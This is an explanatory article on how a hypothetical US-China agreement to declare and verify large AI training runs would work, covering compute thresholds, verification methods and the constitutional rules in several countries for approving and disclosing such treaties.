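# Parliamentary approval and disclosure of agreements on frontier AI development

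## What an agreement on training frontier AI would contain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. In July 2026, according to the Washington think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (control its speed) by coordinating with other countries. An international agreement to do this would need engineers, because each side would want to check the other's computing, and lawyers, because constitutions and statutes determine who may commit a state to an agreement and who gets to read it.

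### Training runs and compute thresholds

A company trains an AI model by running a learning program over a vast body of data on thousands of specialised chips for months. This computation is called a training run, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the amount of arithmetic they do. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is a separate activity called inference.

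A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an agreement's duties apply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both used thresholds. Thresholds are practical because a regulator can count operations, and very large training runs have been a rough proxy for danger, while nobody can yet tell dangerous AI development from safe development with much confidence.

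Take a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Suppose that a chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed, and that a real run achieves 40% of that speed (its utilisation), since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Then:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

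About 29,000 chips would reach the threshold in 100 days, and 100,000 chips would reach it in 29. The 10²⁶ threshold is illustrative. If negotiators chose one ten times higher, reaching it would take ten times as many chip-days, but the legal questions would be the same.

A run of this size is hard to hide in one place. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, so 29,000 of them would draw about 38 megawatts. But the run could be split across six sites, and advances in distributed training, which lets distant data centres train a model together, are making this easier. Each site would then hold around 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone monitoring the power supply would notice. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat could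 afford it.

The threshold also becomes less effective over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and Thiergart, relying on a 2024 estimate, put the reduction at about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. About 3,200 chips could then complete the training in 100 days while staying far below the threshold. Any agreement that fixes a number therefore needs a way to change it. Whether the negotiators can do that on their own or must go back to a parliament each time is both a legal and a technical question.

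### Treaties, approval and other legal terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or with international organisations, that binds the parties under international law. An agreement titled "protocol" or "memorandum" is also a treaty if the parties meant to bind themselves. In US domestic law, "treaty" means only an agreement that two-thirds of the senators present have approved.

Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The executive normally ratifies, after obtaining whatever approval its own law requires, though newspapers often write that a parliament has ratified a treaty. Parliamentary approval is the legislature's consent, where the executive needs that consent before it may bind the state.

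A non-binding instrument is a written understanding that its parties do not intend to be legally binding. A government that breaks one may lose trust but does not breach a treaty. Washington and Beijing have so far got little further than a dialogue on AI and an apparent deal on a channel for reporting incidents. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin expect the two governments to take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. A state-firm agreement is a contract, memorandum or joint commitment between a government and a company, and it is not a treaty because a company is not a state. One example is the White House accord on superintelligence with American AI companies.

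Any agreement, whatever its form, raises three separate questions: who must consent to it, who must be told about it, and what may be kept secret. A government may be free to sign without a vote but still have to send the text to the legislature, and the text may be public from the first day even if no legislator ever votes on it. A parliament may also approve a treaty and leave a technical annex closed to the public. People tend to confuse these questions, assuming that a treaty put to a vote is automatically public and that a deal made without one is automatically secret.

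### The example agreement

These questions are easier to test on a concrete case. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence publication War on the Rocks, describes an imaginary agreement between the United States and China. Neither government has proposed it. With 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold, its terms would be these:

- Each state declares in advance any training run above the threshold on covered chips, meaning the types of chip that the agreement lists.
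- The agreement bans undeclared runs above the threshold. Declared runs may go ahead under monitoring.
- National law in each country obliges AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering.
- A technical secretariat, which both states govern, receives limited reports of chip use, compares them with inventories of chips, and asks for access to a site when the evidence points to a breach.
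- The parties settle beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one.

This example agreement sets no ceiling on AI, so a company may train a model of any size as long as its government declares the run and allows the monitoring. The other state gets warning in return. Daley argues that such a bargain appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A state that believed its lead would be decisive would have no reason to give warning. Daley leaves out the other countries that host chips and cloud services, whose cooperation a real regime would need.

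Others have drafted more ambitious agreements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous AI research, using compute thresholds and chip tracking to enforce the limits. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from August 2026, instead considers rules on which models a company may use and for what, and argues that total training FLOP reveals too little about compliance with such rules.

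The objection has less force against the example agreement, whose only rule is about the size of a training run. But size is an imperfect guide to capability. Daley points out that developers can add real capability after training by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The agreement would not require them to declare this. Notice of large runs is a reasonable warning of powerful models for now, but it may not remain one.

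### How each side would check the other

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. How much verification is enough is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. That year's treaty left out underground tests. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley observes that no technical expert had produced either.

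*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the verification of large-scale computing into several checks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared computing happened as declared and followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that no large stock of undeclared chips exists. Someone trying to cheat needs a gap in only one of these checks, so the regime is roughly as strong as the weakest of them.

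The first step is to locate the chips. Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants fabricate the advanced ones, rather than rely on finding secret data centres later. Owners would register every chip and its location. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample against the register, and install cameras and monitored gates to detect chips being removed. Existing chips would be harder to track because there were already millions in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Newer chips could help by answering timed signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply shows roughly how far away the chip is. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key inside the chip and use it to fake the reply from somewhere else.

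Declarations are easy to write and prove little by themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. An inspector visiting a data centre can count chips but, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would learn essentially nothing about the computers' calculations without special tools. An agreement therefore has to include monitoring of those calculations at the data centre.

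One method is for the operator to keep a register of every job and for inspectors to re-run parts of these jobs in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the job took place. Inspectors then add up the chip-days used by the jobs they have verified. A site with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days available over 100 days, and a secret run at the example threshold needs 2.9 million of them. If inspectors can account for more than 7.1 million, too few remain for a full run at that site. They also have to apply this test to all sites together, since a run can be spread across several.

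Other methods do not require access to the code. Sensors could measure each chip's power use and traffic to infer whether it is training a model or answering users. Scher and Thiergart think a state could evade this method. If training typically used 40% of a chip's capacity and answering users took 20%, the state could slow training to 20%, and the run in the example would take 200 days instead of 100. They are more hopeful about limiting the speed of the cables between groups of chips. Each group of perhaps 128 chips would have fast connections internally and slow ones to everything else. Text answers would still get through, but the large updates that chips must exchange in a distributed training run would not. Models that produce images or video might not work under these limits either.

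A secure processor beside each chip could log or restrict the chip's activity. Both would sit inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Each government would have to trust a device that the other might have sabotaged, and all close monitoring conflicts with protecting military and commercial secrets.

The methods are at very different stages of development. Except where the table names another source, the times below are Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long each method would take to design and put in place. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and even so have low confidence in most of the estimates.

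| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and their locations | Where the declared chips are | Under 1 year |
| Inspections that count chips | Whether the register is right | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored gates and perimeters | Whether chips leave a site | Under 2 years |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Violations of almost any kind | Closest to ready, effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
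| Sensors for power use and traffic | What the chips are probably doing | 1–3 years |
| Location by timed signals | Where a chip is, without a visit | 2–4 years |
| Secure add-on hardware | What the chips are doing, in detail | 2–5 years |
| Re-running jobs in a trusted data centre | Whether declared jobs took place | Possibly years of joint work |

Two years on, the methods in the later rows have moved from proposals to small trials. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo reported in August 2026 that it was building a pilot of the re-running method on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is an engineering firm that makes such tools, so it has an interest in presenting them as workable. By its account, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both its failures and its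 successes. These trials provide useful evidence, but they do not show that the methods would work on 29,000 chips and against a hostile state.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) concluded that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, still describes the available methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research, testing and talks with governments and industry.

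To have the example agreement in force in 2027, the two countries would have to rely on registers, chip counts, cameras and people willing to talk. These methods would require foreign inspectors on private premises, record-keeping duties for companies, and legal protection for employees who report their own government. The agreement depends more on access and domestic law when less of the verification can be done through hardware.

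## How constitutions require parliaments to approve treaties

Most constitutions require the legislature to approve at least some kinds of treaty before the government can make them. An agreement that lets foreign inspectors into private data centres and puts new duties on companies would often need this approval. Constitutions differ on which agreements require a vote, and a few words in an agreement can determine whether it needs one.

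### What counts as approval

Parliamentary approval is the consent that the executive needs before it may bind the state to a treaty. It usually comes after the government has signed the treaty and before it ratifies by delivering a formal document to the other party or to whoever keeps the treaty's records. Approval permits ratification but does not require it, so a government can win the vote and then withhold the document for years, perhaps to see whether the other side ratifies.

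Some parliaments have only a right of scrutiny. They may study a treaty, take evidence and object, but the government does not need a vote in favour. The difference matters most when a parliament does nothing, because the treaty then goes ahead under a scrutiny rule but normally cannot under an approval rule.

Approving a treaty is separate from passing a law to implement it. In a "dualist" country, a treaty has no force in domestic courts until the legislature passes a statute to carry it out. In a "monist" country, an approved treaty becomes part of domestic law without such a statute, at least in principle. British governments have long argued that Parliament has less need of a say on treaties because it votes on the implementing laws. Witnesses disputed this in April 2025 at a hearing for the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025). Mario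 Mendez, a law professor, pointed out that all five Nordic countries are dualist yet require parliamentary approval. Sweden's parliament approved the European Convention on Human Rights and two United Nations human rights covenants without making any of them Swedish law.

The reverse can also happen. Lord Hannay, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations from 1990 to 1995, told the same hearing that he had unknowingly submitted ratifications of agreements when the government had no powers to implement them and no early plans to seek those powers. Under the example agreement, inspectors could then arrive at a laboratory to read its records and find that no law had required it to keep any.

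### How common the requirement is

Arabella Lang, head of public law at the Law Society, told the International Agreements Committee that 148 of 185 constitutions (80%) required parliamentary consent for some or all treaties, according to research from 2019. British reformers now quote this figure. A constitution that requires a vote only on changes of territory counts the same as one that requires a vote on nearly everything. The figure therefore shows that few governments can make every treaty without parliamentary consent, but not how many parliaments would vote on an agreement about AI.

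The requirement has also spread. *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, by Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg, reports a sustained trend towards greater parliamentary involvement across a dataset of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013. Many countries let the executive make some binding agreements without a parliamentary vote, but they usually place significant limits on when it may do so and on the agreement's force in domestic law.

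Most countries inherited their rules on parliamentary approval of treaties, according to *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021). A few models arose in Western Europe in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, spread through the colonial empires and usually survived independence. Another theory is that countries adopt approval rules to make their promises more believable, since a government that goes to the trouble of winning a vote probably means to keep the treaty. The paper tested this and similar theories on a later dataset of 108 countries and found that they explained little.

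Inherited rules may still make a promise more credible, as Cope and colleagues acknowledge. But they also note that a leader who expects a large short-term gain from cheating may go through the trouble of winning a vote and cheat anyway, and that a vote is no evidence of the next leader's intentions. A secret training run could offer such a gain. Approval by the other side's legislature would therefore be some evidence of good faith, though much weaker than an inspector's count of chips.

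### Which agreements need a vote

The United Kingdom alone was making more than 100 treaties a year around 2000, according to the Council of Europe's *Expression of Consent by States to be Bound by a Treaty* (2001). Few parliaments could debate that many, so constitutions have ways to exempt routine agreements from parliamentary approval. Some require approval in general but make exceptions, while others list the kinds of treaty that need it.

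| Where | Rule | What decides whether a vote is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Article 91 of the constitution | Parliament must approve treaties before they bind the Kingdom | Whether a statutory exception applies |
| Germany, Article 59(2) of the Basic Law | The legislature must consent to certain treaties by passing a federal law | "Political relations"; "subjects of federal legislation" |
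| France, Article 53 of the constitution | An act of parliament must authorise listed kinds of treaty | State finances; matters reserved to statute; international organisation |
| South Africa, section 231 of the constitution | Both houses must approve by resolution | Whether the agreement is "technical, administrative or executive" |
| European Union, Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | The Council, where member governments sit, concludes agreements; the European Parliament must consent to listed kinds | Fields of ordinary EU legislation; a "specific institutional framework" |
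| China, Article 67 of the constitution and a 1990 statute | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification | "Political nature"; conflict with Chinese law; a ratification clause |

Suppose that some of the other countries that host chips and cloud services joined the example agreement on the same terms.

The Dutch government would need parliament's approval unless an exception applied. One exception covers agreements that last no more than a year and create no substantial financial obligations, so a one-year trial of chip registers might not need approval, while the permanent version would. The statute that sets out the exceptions, including a narrow one for secret treaties, also allows tacit approval. The government lays the treaty before both chambers, and the law treats it as approved unless either chamber, or a fifth of the members of either, calls for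 an express vote within 30 days. The government can therefore proceed if parliament does nothing, as it can under a scrutiny rule, but a minority can insist on a vote.

In Germany, the record-keeping clause would probably make parliamentary approval necessary, because imposing such a duty on private companies requires a statute. There would also be a good argument that the agreement is political. In 1952 the Federal Constitutional Court limited that term to treaties that directly affect matters such as the state's existence, independence or standing among other states, and it gave disarmament treaties as one example. If negotiators removed the duties on companies and kept only an exchange of notices between governments, the agreement would no longer concern a subject of legislation, and the need for approval would depend only on whether the agreement was political.

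Article 53 of the French constitution lists the kinds of treaty that need parliament's approval, and the list includes neither arms control nor security. The example agreement would still need approval because it deals with matters on which parliament must legislate, namely the basic principles of commercial obligations and serious criminal offences. France would also have to help pay for the technical secretariat, which might count as an international organisation. As in Germany, the government could conclude an agreement without these features without a parliamentary vote, even if it mattered more to national security than many treaties that need one.

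A government in a hurry would be most tempted by South Africa's exception for technical agreements, because chip counts and computing logs sound technical. The High Court in Cape Town dealt with this kind of argument in 2017. South Africa had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia in 2014, and ministers had presented it to parliament as one that needed no approval. The court set that decision aside because of the agreement's contents, including far-reaching commitments on nuclear power plants and liability. By the same reasoning, a promise to admit foreign inspectors and ban undeclared training runs would need approval whatever its title, though a later protocol on the format of the inspectors' reports probably would not.

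The EU would need the European Parliament's consent if the agreement covered a field in which Parliament legislates jointly with the Council, as it did for the AI Act. It could also need consent if the agreement created a joint secretariat, since that might count as a "specific institutional framework". But if the agreement dealt exclusively with the common foreign and security policy, the Council could conclude it without consent. Parliament's role therefore depends heavily on the legal basis that officials choose at the start. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so some governments would probably insist on joining individually, and each would have to follow its own constitution.

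The approval rules also affect later changes to the compute threshold. If the threshold is in the treaty's main text, changing it is an amendment and may need a new vote. The Dutch rules exempt from approval changes to annexes that merely carry out an approved treaty, unless parliament reserved the right to approve them when it approved the original. The EU treaty lets the Council authorise its negotiator in advance to accept changes under a simplified procedure. Because a parliament may never vote on later changes, the best time for it to decide how far the threshold may move is when it first approves the treaty.

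### China

Under China's constitution, the State Council, which is the central government, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members and acts for the full congress between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The president then ratifies them in line with that decision.

A 1990 Chinese statute on treaty-making procedure requires certain agreements to go to the Standing Committee. These include political treaties, treaties on borders, extradition and judicial assistance, agreements whose terms conflict with Chinese law, and agreements that the parties have made subject to ratification. Other agreements may need only the State Council's approval, and the least important are filed without a decision from either body.

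The example agreement looks political because two rivals would monitor each other's most valuable computing. But the statute does not define "political", and Chinese courts cannot review how the government classifies an agreement, so officials could present the same text as technical cooperation between ministries.

A conflict with Chinese law would be a firmer reason to require the legislature's approval, but there might not be one. China's laws on data security and state secrets restrict what companies may hand over to foreigners, but they also let the authorities approve particular transfers. If officials could authorise each of the secretariat's reports under existing powers, there would be no conflict. A standing right for foreign inspectors to enter data centres without permission each time would be much harder to fit within those laws. Unlike in Germany, the duties on laboratories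 might not require the legislature's involvement, because the State Council can impose record-keeping by regulation.

The remaining route is a ratification clause, which the negotiators control. A sentence stating that the agreement is subject to ratification would put it on the statute's list, even if people disagree about whether the agreement is political. American negotiators who want the Standing Committee to vote should ask for that sentence. They may hesitate, because it would normally apply to both countries and would strengthen the case for a US Senate vote.

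The Communist Party controls the Standing Committee, so the vote would not be an independent check like those in Germany and the Netherlands. A treaty that the leadership wanted would almost certainly pass, and how fast it passed would also depend on the leadership. China signed the Paris climate agreement in April 2016, and the Standing Committee approved it that September. In 1996, China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The government later sent it to the legislature, but the Standing Committee has never approved it.

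Ratification would still benefit the other side by putting the leadership's decision on formal record and making it harder for one ministry to claim that another had exceeded its powers. Under the 1990 statute, amendments and withdrawals follow the same procedure as the original treaty, so leaving the agreement lawfully would take a second decision by the Standing Committee. This requirement would make a casual or unannounced exit more awkward, though it would not restrain a leadership determined to leave.

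### The British procedure

In the United Kingdom, Parliament scrutinises treaties, but ministers make them under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without a grant from Parliament. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which made a 1924 convention law, requires ministers to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. According to the UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, if the House of Commons votes against ratification, a minister may state the government's disagreement, and the Commons then has another 21 sitting days to consider the matter. A minister can override a House of Lords vote against ratification by making a statement. In exceptional cases, the Act lets the government ratify a treaty without laying it first.

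By law, the Commons can block a treaty indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it, but it has never used this power. Cope and colleagues count the United Kingdom, as a borderline case, among the countries with a binding approval requirement. The government controls most of the timetable, and Emily Thornberry and Lord Goldsmith complain in PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties* that it has often refused time for a debate. The Lords have voted against a treaty once, in January 2024, over the asylum agreement with Rwanda.

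The Lords committee that Goldsmith chaired reviewed this procedure in a September 2025 report and called it "a weak and insufficient mechanism for securing meaningful accountability", according to Wired-Gov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025). It wanted ministers to grant one extension of the 21 days whenever the committee gave good reasons, unless they could explain why the delay was unworkable. In the long term, it wanted a law requiring Parliament's consent to significant treaties. In *Treaty scrutiny*, an article for the Hansard Society, Goldsmith (2025) added that Parliament usually gets three to four months to examine a free trade agreement because the government shares the signed text early. Other treaties do not get this treatment, however important they are.

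The government rejected any fundamental reform in its reply of 3 December 2025, according to the International Agreements Committee. The Lords debated the exchange on 16 March 2026. Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026) records the minister, Baroness Chapman, arguing that a compulsory vote would risk limiting the government's flexibility to negotiate. She offered earlier notice of coming treaties and better explanatory documents, and agreed to reconsider extensions. She also accepted that debating an implementing law does not fully replace scrutiny of the treaty. Chapman said that Westminster gets as much time as Canada's parliament and more than those of Australia and New Zealand, but the committee's main complaint was about the lack of a vote.

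The two sides disagree about how a veto affects negotiators. Lord Kerr, a former diplomat, told the debate that British negotiators would be stronger if the other side knew that ratification was not a formality, because the British could refuse a demand by saying that Parliament would never accept it. Chapman feared a loss of speed and flexibility. Her concern matters when a deal has to take effect within days, but much less for a verified agreement on AI. Some of the verification methods would take years to build, whereas even a full extension, to 42 sitting days, lasts about three months in an ordinary parliamentary year.

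Ministers would have to lay the example agreement before Parliament if Britain joined it as a treaty subject to ratification, but the Act would not apply if the text took effect on signature alone. According to Hansard, Goldsmith warned that amendments can also go unscrutinised even when the original treaty was scrutinised, so a later rise in the compute threshold might never come before Parliament.

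### When a government skips the vote

A government that ratifies a treaty without the approval its constitution requires usually still binds the state. Under Article 46 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may plead a breach of its own law on treaty-making to invalidate its consent only if the breach was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state following normal practice and acting in good faith.

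The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the text, had at first proposed nearly the opposite rule, that a treaty would bind a state only if the proper body had consented under that state's constitution. It changed its mind partly because governments can control their own representatives and because states that discover a constitutional defect in a treaty usually have other reasons for wanting to escape it.

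The International Court of Justice's 2002 judgment in *Cameroon v Nigeria* shows how hard the test is to meet. In 1975 the two heads of state had signed a declaration that extended their maritime boundary. Nigeria later argued that the declaration did not bind it because the Supreme Military Council had never approved it, as Nigeria's constitution required at the time. The Court agreed that a rule about who may sign treaties is fundamental. But it held that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has properly publicised it, since other countries may presume that a head of state can commit the country. It added that states have no general duty to keep up with each other's constitutional law. In 2017 the Court went further in a case between Somalia and Kenya and treated a memorandum as binding even though Somalia's parliament had rejected it.

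If China's president signed the example agreement as a binding text and the Standing Committee never voted, the United States could still hold China to it. China could make a similar argument if an American president signed without the Senate's approval, although the Senate's role in treaties is so well known that this breach would be more likely than most to count as manifest. A judge would probably never rule on either argument, because neither country accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The United States has also never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it regards much of it as customary law.

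Negotiators can avoid the problem with a clause under which the agreement takes effect only after each government has confirmed in writing that it has completed its domestic procedures. The agreement is then delayed until parliament has held any required vote. Without such a clause, domestic courts have to enforce the voting requirement, as they did over South Africa's nuclear agreement. Verdier and Versteeg's survey found that many legal systems also provide for constitutional review of treaties before ratification, when a court can still prevent a breach.

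Leaving a treaty is easier still, because a withdrawal notice from the executive is normally valid under international law even if domestic law required a vote first. Several countries have recently begun to require parliamentary approval for withdrawal, according to *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, and the Dutch constitution applies the same rule to leaving as to joining. A long notice period would be useful in an agreement on training runs because it would give a legislature or a court time to intervene, and the other state time to react, before the monitoring stopped.

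### The Council of Europe's AI convention

So far one binding treaty devoted to AI has entered these procedures. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the European Union, which is not a member state, had ratified the convention, so it still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

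The EU ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence 20 months after signing it in September 2024, and about 18 of those months passed before the European Parliament voted. The Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite that headline, the EU had already signed the convention, and the vote allowed the Council of the EU to conclude it. Ratification followed on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

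Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, suggests why other governments have been slow to ratify. Ratification can require a parliamentary decision, agreement between ministries, a check against existing law and sometimes new legislation. Governments may also be wary of the conference of parties that the convention would set up to interpret it and follow its implementation, and they already get some of the credit for having signed. While a signatory decides whether to ratify, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this obligation is much weaker than a duty to carry out the treaty.

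The convention's obligations are fairly light. It sets out principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which parties implement in domestic law. Each party chooses how to address the risks from private companies that are not acting on behalf of a public authority. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private actors directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

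Article 3 excludes from the convention most of what the example agreement covers. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run takes place before a model is available for use, so a company in a state that had ratified the convention could train a model of any size without the convention requiring notice to another government. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise concludes that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

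## Who must approve an agreement in the United States

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and describes no other way to make an international agreement. But presidents now make most international agreements as executive agreements, which don't need that vote. In Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), a study of how long international agreements last, treaties make up about 5% of the US agreements covered and only 1% of those on defence. Both forms bind the United States under international law, so other countries have little reason to care which one it uses, but the choice determines who within the United States can stop an agreement.

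### The routes to a binding commitment

The president's officials negotiate and sign a treaty. The president then sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee usually holds hearings and drafts a resolution of consent. Senators can attach conditions, for example on how the United States will interpret a clause. If two-thirds vote in favour, the president may ratify the treaty. The Senate has no deadline, and the president cannot force a vote. The House of Representatives has no vote on the treaty. According to Schütze, in *Parliamentary Democracy and International Treaties*, Alexander Hamilton defended this exclusion by arguing that the House was too large and changeable to provide the secrecy and speed that diplomacy required.

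Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary statute. It may vote on a finished text, as it did when the United States joined the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund in the 1940s, or authorise a type of agreement in advance without seeing the final terms before signature. In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave the president wide discretion over tariffs in dealings with other countries, and later courts built on that decision. Advance authorisation is now much more common. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that the State Department cites statutes more often than any other authority for executive agreements. Some of these statutes do not mention agreements. For a payment to Canada over flood control on the Columbia River, for example, the department cited an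 existing treaty and a law that only provided the money.

Most American scholars think that a statute can replace the Senate's two-thirds vote in nearly every field. Louis Henkin, a leading authority on foreign relations law, broadly agreed but expected doubts about using a statute for a major alliance or disarmament agreement. Congress had already approved one arms agreement by statute in 1972, after President Nixon signed two with the Soviet Union on the same day. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty went to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. The interim agreement limiting offensive missiles went to both houses, which approved it by joint resolution, a form of statute.

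A treaty can also authorise later agreements. In *Wilson v. Girard* (1957) the Supreme Court upheld an agreement on criminal jurisdiction over American troops in Japan, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for it. The Congressional Research Service points out that senators knew of the planned agreement when they voted, and that the Court might otherwise have ruled differently. The United States has ratified no AI treaty that could support the example agreement. But if the Senate approved the example agreement as a treaty, it could authorise later protocols on matters such as the format of the inspectors' reports.

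The remaining route relies on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution to command the armed forces and conduct foreign relations.

| Route | Who must agree | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Senate | 67 of 100 senators |
| Statute approving a finished text | House and Senate | 218 of 435 representatives and 51 senators, though it usually takes 60 senators to end debate |
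| Statute authorising agreements in advance | House and Senate, when they pass the statute | No further vote on the text |
| Agreement under an earlier treaty | Senate, when it approves the earlier treaty | No further vote on the text |
| President's own powers | President | None |

### How far the president can go alone

The Supreme Court has upheld agreements of this last kind mainly when they settled financial claims between countries. *United States v. Belmont* (1937) concerned letters exchanged when the United States recognized the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had transferred its claims to certain assets in the United States, and the Court enforced the transfer despite contrary New York law. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld much of the deal that had freed the American hostages in Iran, including the suspension of lawsuits against Iran in American courts. It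 did so partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements.

The president's authority is less certain outside that field. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an agreement with Canada on potato imports because the agreement bypassed a procedure set by Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court described the power to settle claims as narrow. It also held that President George W. Bush could not order Texas courts to obey an international judgment when Congress had not made the underlying treaty obligation part of domestic law.

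The State Department has nonetheless relied on Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, the agreement that established the Board of Peace, and economic agreements with countries in the Indo-Pacific. For some of these it cited only the power to conduct foreign relations. As the Congressional Research Service notes, Article II does not expressly mention that power, and the courts have said little about how far it extends.

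On this basis a president could plausibly promise to notify Beijing of training runs by federal agencies. Imposing duties on private companies is harder because it requires a statute. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, might cover some of these duties. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Act would in any case be a weak basis for letting foreign inspectors into private data centres. When the United States accepted international inspection of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate approved the treaty in 1997 and Congress passed a separate law in 1998, which requires a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry.

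A president who signed the whole example agreement alone would be promising China things that only Congress could provide. If Congress then refused to pass the necessary law, the United States would be in breach of the agreement, since a country cannot normally use gaps in its own law as an excuse.

### Is training computation an armament?

In arms control, Congress has tried to close off some of these routes. Section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code forbids certain actions that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way. It makes exceptions for treaties and for agreements that Congress authorises by further legislation, so it does not require a two-thirds Senate vote. When approving arms treaties since the early 1990s, the Senate has repeatedly declared that it intends to approve such limits only as treaties, but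 these declarations do not change the section.

The section would cover the example agreement only if all of these premises were true:

1. The agreement legally obliges the United States.
2. The computing that it regulates counts as armaments, or the agreement limits the armed forces themselves.
3. The obligation reduces or limits them.
4. The limit is militarily significant.
5. The president is acting under a statute.

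Assuming the agreement is binding, the first question is whether "armaments" includes training computation. The case for including it is that armed forces use frontier AI, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips on security grounds, and the same chapter of the Code defines arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds". A cluster that trains a model for cyberattacks could be compared to an arms factory.

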